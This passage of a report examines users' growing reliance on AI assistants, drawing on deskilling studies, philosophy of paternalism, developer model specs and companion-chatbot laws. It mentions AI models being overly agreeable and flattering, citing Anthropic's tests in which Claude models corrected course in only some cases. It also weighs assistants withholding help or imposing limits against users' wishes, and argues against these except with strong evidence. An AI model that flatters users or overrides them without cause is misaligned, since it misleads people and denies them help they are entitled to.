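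This is compatible with the research on reassurance, because the paradox concerns sensitive responses to real distress, not repeated answers to the same question about the stove. SPACE also has parents accept the child's fear before they change anything. In *Social support is a balancing act*, Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022) likewise consider a partner's support for dependence together with support for independence.

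However, the paradox may not hold for the people most at risk. *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* found that people with more dependent attitudes felt slightly more depressed and thought they had less support the day after receiving emotional support from a romantic partner. Support made no significant difference for people with fewer such attitudes.

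The analysis adjusted for the previous day's mood and recent stress, but partners may still have given more support when they sensed trouble coming. Support could also worsen a person's mood the next day and still leave them more independent six months later. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that more comfort always makes a dependent person stronger.

The paradox also might not apply to an assistant, because dependence on an assistant can displace human relationships, including the one with a partner who offers comfort after a bad day. An assistant that accepts a user's distress may make her braver, but it could also give her less reason to call her sister.

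### What could transfer to an assistant

A therapist and patient normally agree on what they are trying to achieve. An assistant has no treatment contract, cannot diagnose the user, and is available at any hour. Geurtzen and colleagues (2018) list round-the-clock help among the suspected causes of dependence on care, although they did not test this. Humans gave all the help in the SPACE trials and the therapy studies, so applying the findings to software is a guess.

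The safest of clinicians' methods for an assistant to borrow are those that do little harm if it has misjudged the user. Acknowledging a worry and expressing confidence in the user will seldom hurt someone who is coping well. Asking who else the user can talk to is also low-risk, and it addresses the belief that nobody else can help. Withholding an answer is much riskier, because someone who asks about chest pain for the third time may be seeking reassurance or may be having a heart attack. Clinicians who advise relatives to stop answering a patient's requests for reassurance have usually assessed the patient first.

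Repeated reassurance still deserves attention, because an assistant could feed the cycle more easily than a relative could. A wife will eventually get tired of the question about the gas and say so, but an assistant won't get tired. If it has memory, it could notice that the question is the same and the facts haven't changed, and then discuss the worry instead of the stove.

An assistant would need the user's agreement before reducing its help. Parents in SPACE tell their child the plan even though they have authority over the child. An adult who uses an assistant hasn't asked anyone to treat her, and if it quietly became less helpful, she would probably switch to another one. If she has said she wants to rely on it less, the assistant could offer to reduce one kind of help at a time.

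Providers could imitate spaced therapy sessions by limiting access to the assistant. But good practice also keeps the therapist available in a crisis, and a fixed limit might lock a user out during one. A schedule that the user sets and can override is closer to what therapists do.

The advice on endings is most useful when a provider retires a model. Early notice of the retirement date and some help preparing for it would have been better for the user who mourned GPT-4o as an only friend.

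Supervision is harder to replace. Therapists at the clinic that Glanert and colleagues studied had weekly supervision, so a colleague could notice if a therapist was holding on to a patient. A separate model could review how the assistant treats people who rely on it heavily, but it would need to be independent of the teams whose success depends on how much people use the product.

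## How can help with tasks leave a person's own skills intact?

Teachers and therapists try to help people in ways that leave them able to manage alone. Experiments with AI suggest that help harms a skill mainly when the assistant does the part the person needs to practise. When people use the same software for hints and explanations, they can learn as much as they would without it, and sometimes more. It is less clear whether experienced people lose skills they already have.

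### Too much help and too little

A student stuck on an equation may give up without help, but she gets no practice if someone solves it for her. The learning researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this the assistance dilemma. No fixed amount of help resolves it, because a hint that a beginner needs may spoil the problem for someone who was about to solve it.

The usual answer is scaffolding, in which a tutor gives a learner just enough support to do what she can't yet do alone, then withdraws it as she improves. A tutor teaching fractions might first work through a whole problem, then leave the last step to the student, then the last two, and finally have her solve one alone. If she fails, the tutor goes back to doing one more of the steps. An ordinary assistant has no such schedule, so it may give her a full solution on the fiftieth request as on the first. To withdraw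 help across sessions, it would need to remember how much help she needed last time.

Waiting for people to ask doesn't solve the dilemma either, because many don't ask when they should. Liu and colleagues built survey software that offered explanations when a person seemed to be struggling, and the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%. This shows that well-timed explanations help people answer correctly, but it doesn't show that anyone learned more, because people had the explanations in front of them as they answered.

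Other students ask for help too often. Many tutoring programs give hints in stages, from a general pointer to the answer itself, and some students click straight through to the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which these students tended to learn less. A program can detect the habit from its logs, for example when a student requests the next hint before she could have read the last one, or makes several rapid guesses in a row. Some students who did this already knew the material, so in 2004 Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and Koedinger trained a detector to pick out those whose learning suffered.

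In a chat, a detector has to interpret requests instead of clicks. Maier and colleagues built one that sorts help with each problem into four levels: none, guidance, an intermediate result, or the complete answer. It correctly labelled all 198 test dialogues, but these were synthetic and about fractions, where a request for the answer is easy to recognise. It would be harder to tell when help with an essay becomes writing it for the user.

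### An ordinary chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on AI and learning, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without help. The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising.

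One group had only its textbooks and notes. Another had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version of the same model, instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and common mistakes. The scores below combine the textbook group's averages with the estimated effects in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

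| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged, so it prevented the harm but did not make the students better at mathematics.

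Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the harm was students' use of the chatbot as a "crutch", rather than the chatbot's mistakes. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. But students did not do significantly worse on exam problems when the chatbot made more errors of logic on the matching practice problem. If the researchers are right about the cause, the greater accuracy of newer models won't remove the problem, and may tempt students to rely on them more.

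The experiment doesn't show how much of the tutoring version's advantage came from withholding answers, because that version also had the correct solutions. The experiment also measured what students failed to learn, not whether they lost skills they already had.

Students misjudged how the chatbots affected their learning. Those who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. An assistant that asks users whether they are still learning may therefore get a sincere but mistaken answer.

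### Programmers learning something new

Adults at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though the company describes it as "17% lower". The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

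Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
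| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 86% comes from just two people. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more motivated or better programmers, and those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start. The table is still useful as a list of habits to test. People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, even though the AI would have done the work for them.

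The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. The researchers also told participants to work as fast as they could. Someone learning Trio for her own project might have asked for more explanation than the participants did, and someone with a manager waiting might have asked for less.

In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. These were crowd workers with a reason to finish quickly, so the result is little evidence of compulsion, but it suggests that telling people not to use AI often won't be enough.

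### When AI helps people learn

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite of the Turkish result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool and others could use none. All then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

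The difference probably comes from what the AI took over. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. The test was about the topic, so the AI had freed time for what the test measured. In Turkey, the AI took over the problem-solving that the exam tested. This explanation is incomplete, because the students who had spent less time on writing also did better on style and relevance in essays they wrote unaided a week later. One session is probably too short to weaken anyone's writing.

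The benefits also depended on how students used the AI. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept their test gains a week later, while those who had the AI draft for them lost the improvement in essay quality once they no longer had access to it. As with the programmers, students chose their own approach.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 earlier randomised experiments. The average effect of AI on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, against a loss of 0.19 for the ordinary chatbot in Turkey. Many of the gains came from systems designed to coach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, for instance, mathematics hints written by ChatGPT produced gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% without help. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a person learns when they ask a general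 assistant for the answer.

Practical skills seem to follow the same pattern. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching a kidney wound themselves while an AI display showed them an expert's path to follow. They stayed ahead of other trainees when tested without the display.

Finished work doesn't show whether a person has learned from AI or let it replace practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. A pattern in practice records that may reflect AI use was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among users linked to elite contest teams. If someone uses an assistant for every exercise, the provider would therefore need to see an occasional unaided attempt to know whether she is still improving.

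### Do experts lose what they already know?

The most worrying evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it.

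*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study that compared 1,443 procedures from the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. Doctors' unaided detection rate, the share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

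A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. Adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' share after AI was about the same as before, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI.

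Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be a temporary lapse in vigilance that ends when doctors stop using the AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it hadn't improved their detection rate. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few procedures after they stopped using it, which makes their result less certain.

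A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection held steady, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls reassuring. But doctors may improve with three more years of practice, which could hide a small loss. Overall, the evidence that AI stops beginners from learning a skill is stronger than the evidence that it takes one away from experts. Endoscopists still do the procedure themselves, so these results may not apply to a lawyer who hasn't drafted a contract in two years.

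### Asking people to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think before she accepts an AI's advice. The software might ask for her own answer first, make her wait for the recommendation, or show it only if she requests it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested these methods with 199 people. Participants who used them accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw a recommendation with a simple explanation.

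But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a provider that chooses designs by user ratings would tend to discard the most effective ones. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need them least. The experiment measured only decisions made with AI, so it can't show whether forcing people to think preserves their skill when the AI is gone.

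Maier and colleagues measured that directly, with a gentler method. They had 704 British adults practise fractions and then take a test without AI. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. The note didn't tell them to use the assistant less. For others, a correct answer earned fewer points if they had asked for more help.

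The notes roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. People who saw them also did better on the test, averaging 64% to 67%, compared with 58% to 62% for people who had AI but no notes. The points reduced overall use of the assistant but had no significant effect on either outcome. The notes mainly made people less likely to ask for several complete answers in a row. After asking for one, people asked for the next 56% of the time with the notes and 70% without them.

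The benefit is uncertain. The effect on test scores was barely significant on a one-sided test, and people who saw the notes did about as well as those who had practised without AI (65%). Working on fractions for a single session is also very different from working with an assistant for months. Still, the notes left the decision to the user without taking anything away from her.

The assistant's default behaviour may have mattered more than the notes. It gave guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% of the people who used it without notes or points ever asked. That group's test scores were not significantly lower than those of people without AI. In an earlier experiment with fractions, AI did reduce unaided performance, and 61% of participants said they had used it mainly for answers.

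Starting with guidance also has an advantage over refusing to give answers. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and that people get around the restriction by using an ordinary chatbot when one is available. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have learning modes that favour guiding questions, but these modes help only people who choose to use them.

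### What about calculators?

All this assumes the skill is worth keeping. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds. Calculators also didn't do the damage many teachers feared. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, where heavy use seemed to hold back average pupils who were still learning the basics.

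Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually have minor consequences. They argue that language models are different because the models make mistakes and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, which much else depends on.

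The argument about mistakes is getting weaker. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish school's problems wrong, but today's models do far better, and for many tasks they are already more reliable than the person asking. The argument about breadth still holds. A person using a calculator still chooses which sum to do, but an assistant can choose the question, answer it and judge the answer. Someone who hands over all three steps has no independent way to notice that the question was wrong.

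A person can reasonably hand a skill over to an AI if she won't need it when the AI is unavailable, can recognise a bad result without it, doesn't need it to learn something else, and doesn't care about doing the task herself. Formatting a bibliography easily meets these conditions. Finding polyps during a colonoscopy doesn't, because the AI may be switched off and a missed growth may go unnoticed for years. A child who still has to learn algebra needs to be able to work with fractions herself, but an adult who has finished school may be able to leave them to the AI.

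Being able to recognise a bad result matters more as assistants take on harder work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, so they had no existing skill in it to lose. Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developer. A developer who uses AI to build her first phone app doesn't need to know how to write every line, but she or a colleague should be able to tell whether it leaks its users' passwords.

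People who make the same request can therefore need different help. A tourist who asks for a Spanish translation probably just wants the sentence, while someone moving to Madrid may want to try translating it first. The assistant cannot tell from the request alone which of them is asking.

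## When does concern about dependence become paternalism?

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. An assistant that holds back help because a user seems dependent may be doing this, and with much less information about her than a friend or doctor would have. Philosophical debate about when such interference is acceptable suggests that an assistant may check whether someone's reliance is really her choice, but should almost never overrule an adult who has thought about it.

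### Checking a choice or overruling it

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to force him. Mill's best-known exception is a man who starts to cross an unsafe bridge when nobody has time to warn him. Anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide. He also made exceptions for children and for people too delirious or absorbed to think properly.

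The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because one believes it will make her better off. A provider is paternalistic in this sense if it secretly makes its replies duller for one user so that she will come back less often, for her own good. It also deceives her. Capping everyone's messages is not paternalistic if the provider does it only to save computing power.

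A company can interfere with a user's liberty by declining to help her, even if she can use another assistant. Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions as well as acts, and switching is hardest for the people who depend on the product most.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means intervening only to find out whether a choice is informed and voluntary, or to prevent one that isn't. Hard paternalism means overriding even an informed, voluntary choice. Suppose a woman consults an assistant before every decision. Asking whether she is happy with the habit is at most soft paternalism. If she understands the risks and wants to continue, refusing to answer until she has called a friend is hard paternalism.

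Compulsion blurs this distinction. If a man has tried for weeks to stop opening the app at three in the morning, it is unclear whether he is choosing to open it. Soft paternalism could therefore permit a lot of interference, and a provider could justify even more by calling any heavy use compulsive. Feinberg argued that voluntariness comes in degrees, and that we should require more of it when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. Most reliance on assistants doesn't risk such harm, so an ordinary, slightly careless choice should usually count as voluntary enough.

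### What the user says, what she would endorse and what is good for her

The simplest way to judge whether a user's reliance is acceptable is to go by what the user says now. This is respectful and requires no guesswork, but it fails when a user contradicts what he said earlier in a clearer state of mind. Suppose a man tells the assistant on Sunday that these conversations are ruining his sleep. Two nights later, at three in the morning, he says he is fine and wants to keep talking. If the assistant considers only his latest message, it ignores the earlier one, which was just as much his own view and came when he was better able to think.

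Another standard is what the user would endorse on reflection. Anthropic uses this standard in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. One of the constitution's examples is a person who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The standard also works well for the sleepless man, since on reflection he wants to go to bed.

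Judging reliance by whether the user endorses it on reflection works less well for someone who has spent a year talking his life over with an assistant and has calmly concluded that friends aren't worth the trouble. He endorses his reliance, but he did the reflecting with the assistant, which may have agreed with him at every step. In most cases the assistant also has to guess what a user would endorse. The user can't easily refute that guess, because any objection could be taken as a sign of too little reflection.

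A provider could instead ask what is good for the user, whatever she thinks about it, but the answer depends on her circumstances. A housebound widow of 84 whose friends have died might talk to an assistant every evening because it is the best company available to her. She would struggle without it, so by the usual definition she is dependent. Human company might well be better for her, but she has none to go back to. Giving up AI made Zhao and colleagues' participants slightly less lonely on average, but most of them had used it mainly for productivity. If the assistant cut back its company because of that average, the widow would have less support.

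None of these standards is safe to use alone, but each can inform a different part of the decision. The assistant should normally follow what the user says now. Her earlier or more considered statements can give it a reason to ask whether she has changed her mind. Evidence about what is good for people can help it decide what to offer her, such as information about a local visiting service, but does not give it authority to take anything away.

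### Autonomy that depends on other people

All three standards treat the user as someone who decides alone. Relational accounts of autonomy, such as those in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), start from the observation that people learn to make their own decisions through relationships, and often need other people's support to keep doing so. On this view, relying on an assistant is no more a loss of autonomy than relying on a sister. The relationship should be judged mainly by whether it leaves the user more confident in her own judgement and with more options.

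The philosopher Andrea Westlund argues that autonomous people are ready to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. If a woman tells her sister that she is about to quit her job, her sister will probably ask why. An assistant that agrees with everything never asks, so the woman gets no practice in defending or revising her decision. This is a reason to worry about flattery even without evidence that it makes users unhappy.

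OpenAI has adopted a similar aim in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the five values as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". By that definition, advice can support autonomy if it leaves the user better able to decide next time.

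Some relational theorists go further and hold that a person who habitually defers to others lacks autonomy even if she sincerely approves of deferring. That could explain what is troubling about the man who has talked himself out of friendship. But the principle is dangerous in a company's hands, because the company could dismiss any contented user's objections as a symptom of dependence. It is safer to use relational accounts to look for options that the user lacks. If the widow stopped seeing people when her bus route closed, limiting her evening conversations with the assistant would take away another option without giving her back a way to see people.

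### Asking in advance to be stopped

Self-binding, as philosophers call it, is arranging in advance to restrict one's own later choices. It largely avoids the charge of paternalism because the person has consented beforehand. Odysseus, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told the crew to ignore him if he begged for release. An assistant with memory could offer something similar, since a request made in one session could take effect in another.

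*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes an example in the October 2026 Model Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering it right away violates the Spec because it ignores his earlier request, and flatly refusing violates it because it takes that request too far. The recommended reply asks whether he wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding.

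That seems right for a first lapse. But someone with a real compulsion may say every night that tonight is an exception, and by the fifth night the question is a formality. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The cake example is a weak guide to dependence for the same reason.

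Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers block themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't lift the block early. An assistant shouldn't let a user block all its functions this way, because she might need its help in an emergency. She could instead choose a narrow restriction, such as no conversations about her ex after midnight, and decide in advance how she can lift it. A 20-minute delay might be enough, because a craving may fade in that time, whereas someone who has changed her mind for a good reason will still want to go ahead.

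Self-binding also requires an accurate record. The new Spec, 日本時事新聞 reports, requires the model to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. If a memory entry reading "wants to use the assistant less" came from a passing joke about screen time, enforcing it would hold the user to a commitment they never made.

### More intrusion needs more evidence

When nobody is sure who needs help, public health has a rule that more intrusive policies need stronger justification. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, set out this rule in 2007, ranking government policies from doing nothing, through providing information, to removing choice altogether. The same rule suits an AI assistant's response to a user's dependence.

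Let p be the probability that a user is dependent and that a given response would help her. Let B be the benefit if so, and C the harm if not. The response does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

The amount of evidence a response needs therefore rises with the harm it could do if it is wrong. The ratios in the table are invented, and only their order matters.

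| Response | Harm if the assistant is wrong | C : B | Evidence needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Mild annoyance, or a feeling of being watched | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Suggest a change | She feels judged and may stop confiding | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| Impose a limit | She loses help, perhaps when she needs it most | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Report to a third party | She loses privacy and trust, and possibly her safety | 19 : 1 | 95% |

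Under the earlier screening assumptions, only about 12% of single flags are correct. If asking a question helps half of the users who are dependent, the chance that it helps a flagged user (p) is 6%, and even the question fails the test. Making an offer to every user, such as a private chart of their own sessions, avoids this problem. Repetition also changes the calculation, because a question that barely bothers a user the first time becomes nagging by the fifth.

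Even a high probability of dependence doesn't justify a limit if something gentler would work as well. If a question would lead someone to cut down on her own, the extra intrusion of a limit adds no benefit (B is zero). Limits can also do harm. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality, and a sudden restriction might feel similar. Consent makes the harm far smaller, so a limit the user has requested needs little evidence of dependence.

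An adult's dependence alone should not justify a report to anyone. A woman may confide in an assistant because her husband controls whom she sees, and a message to her family could reach him. The formula allows an exception when someone's life is in immediate danger, because B is then very large, but the danger would justify acting even in a user's first session.

### What developers promise

The October 2026 Spec warns against paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it must leave the choice to her and not treat its prediction of what she will think later as a decision she has already made.

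The Spec says that when a request conflicts with a skill the user has said she wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose whether it does the task for her or works on it with her. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec also tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The model should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not replace her relationships.

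These are mostly defaults. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI (2026) explains that it reserves fixed rules for matters such as serious physical harm, and gives users and developers control over much of the rest because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom. The drawback is that a user who is losing control can tell the model to stop mentioning her friends. The Spec now also leaves most matters of style to the user. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm models produced the most attachment, so some users will probably choose the style most likely to make them dependent.

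Anthropic's constitution gives Claude more room for judgement, allowing it to act differently when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest, even if they haven't said so. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution recommends that Claude provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Mowshowitz more generally contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A model that uses judgement can respond to cases the rules don't cover, but its interventions are harder for users to predict.

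Users don't always welcome concern. Mr Branding (2025), a marketing blog, writes that some feel ChatGPT overreacts and interrupts normal chats with warnings. This is weak evidence, but Anthropic has seen something similar in its testing. It had its late-2025 models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been too agreeable. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback. It had reduced this tendency in Opus because it could feel excessive to users.

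That test measured flattery rather than dependence, but it still shows a developer accepting less correction partly because people dislike it. Their annoyance doesn't prove that the correction was wrong, since a person with a compulsion may resent a question that would help them. But annoying users can do harm, because someone who confides in a chatbot to escape judgement may move to a companion app with fewer safeguards.

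Respect for autonomy also suits a company that earns money when people keep using its product. OpenAI partly addresses this concern by committing to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But the company decides what counts as beneficial, so outsiders would need usage data to check whether it keeps this commitment. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also concedes its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

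### What the law requires

Legislators have so far written rules mainly for companion chatbots, and the rules differ most in how they treat adults.

| Law | In force since | Services covered | Main duties towards adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | AI that simulates a sustained relationship | A protocol for suicidal or self-harming users, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human |
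| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | A protocol for suicidal or self-harming users, and disclosure that the chatbot is AI if people could mistake it for a human |
| China's measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Detection of distress, intervention in crises and limits on excessive use |

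The two American laws require almost nothing about adult dependence. New York's reminders must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California enacted SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), and the law lets people harmed by violations sue. From July 2027, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but neither law requires them to count the users who seem unable to cope without the chatbot.

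Whether a general assistant falls under these laws depends on their definitions. The California bill, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it in 2025, defined the chatbots it covered by their capabilities, including sustaining a relationship "across multiple interactions". An assistant with memory could plausibly meet that definition. New York's definition combines remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that checks on a user's wellbeing without being asked might therefore look more like a companion to a New York court.

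China has gone much further. Five agencies jointly published its measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. An earlier official safety framework had listed addiction and dependence among the risks of human-like AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese policy discussions often cite the American lawsuit against the companion company Character.AI over a boy's death.

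SiliconANGLE (2025) described a draft of the rules that would have required platforms to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to assess users' emotions. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that the final measures require platforms to detect emotional distress and limit excessive use. A break prompt lets the user decide whether to stop, but limiting an adult who wants to continue would be hard paternalism. The measures also require platforms to give users full control over their personal data, which may be difficult to combine with monitoring their feelings.

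The Chinese measures don't cover customer service, work assistance, education or scientific research. So they don't protect a student who can no longer write without AI or a programmer who can't code without it, and the American laws don't address that problem either.

The timers in California's law, New York's law and the Chinese draft all measure continuous use, so they miss the frequent use that Milton and colleagues linked to self-reported dependence. Someone who opens an app 20 times a day for five minutes each time would never reach the two- or three-hour mark. She would see New York's opening notice, but it only discloses that the companion isn't human. None of these timers compares use from one week to the next.

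### Children and teenagers

Mill excluded children from his harm principle because they are still developing the judgement that it protects. Feinberg argued more specifically that children have a right to an open future, so adults should avoid closing off choices that a child will want to make later. A boy of 14 who lets an assistant write his apologies may never learn how to make up with a friend, whereas a woman of 40 who does the same gives up a skill she already has.

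The case for intervening is therefore stronger with minors, and an assistant needs less evidence to justify a limit. Many young people are also affected. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 12% of teenagers and 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. They also cite the Character.AI lawsuit, in which a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a chatbot and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. The parties have since settled, so no court has ruled on what caused his death.

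Reporting to parents still needs care, because a parent is often the right person to tell but may also be the person the teenager is confiding about. The Model Spec has extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, including one on involving trusted adults when safety is at stake, and "trusted" is a better criterion than "parent". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

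Written principles don't guarantee a safe product. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas.

Anthropic avoids some of these questions by requiring Claude's users to be at least 18. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. This prevents a teenager from becoming more dependent on Claude, but a teenager who already relies on it loses access suddenly, without the gradual ending that therapists recommend. A provider could reduce that harm by giving notice and pointing the user to other help before closing the account.

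California's extra duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors. Operators must tell these users that they are talking to AI and, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, remind them to take a break at least every three hours. They must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The law firm ZwillGen stresses the word "knows". That requirement gives companies an incentive not to find out their users' ages, because the duties cover only the minors they know about. But a company that estimates ages could mistakenly subject an adult to a child's restrictions until she proves her age.

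## What should the assistant say and do as reliance grows?

An assistant can respond to growing reliance in at least seven ways, which the table lists from least to most intrusive. The first two suit every user and need no evidence of dependence, but each one after that needs more evidence than the last. An assistant doesn't have to try them in order. If a user says she wants to cut down, for example, it can go straight to agreeing on a change.

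| Response | When to use it | What the assistant could say | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inviting attachment | With everyone, from the first session | "Goodbye, and good luck tomorrow." | The assistant becomes cold |
| Build the user's own capacity | She brings a worry or task that she will face again | "What helped the last time this happened?" | She wanted help and got homework |
| Ask an open question | The same need keeps returning | "What do you get from checking these with me, and what does it cost you?" | She feels watched |
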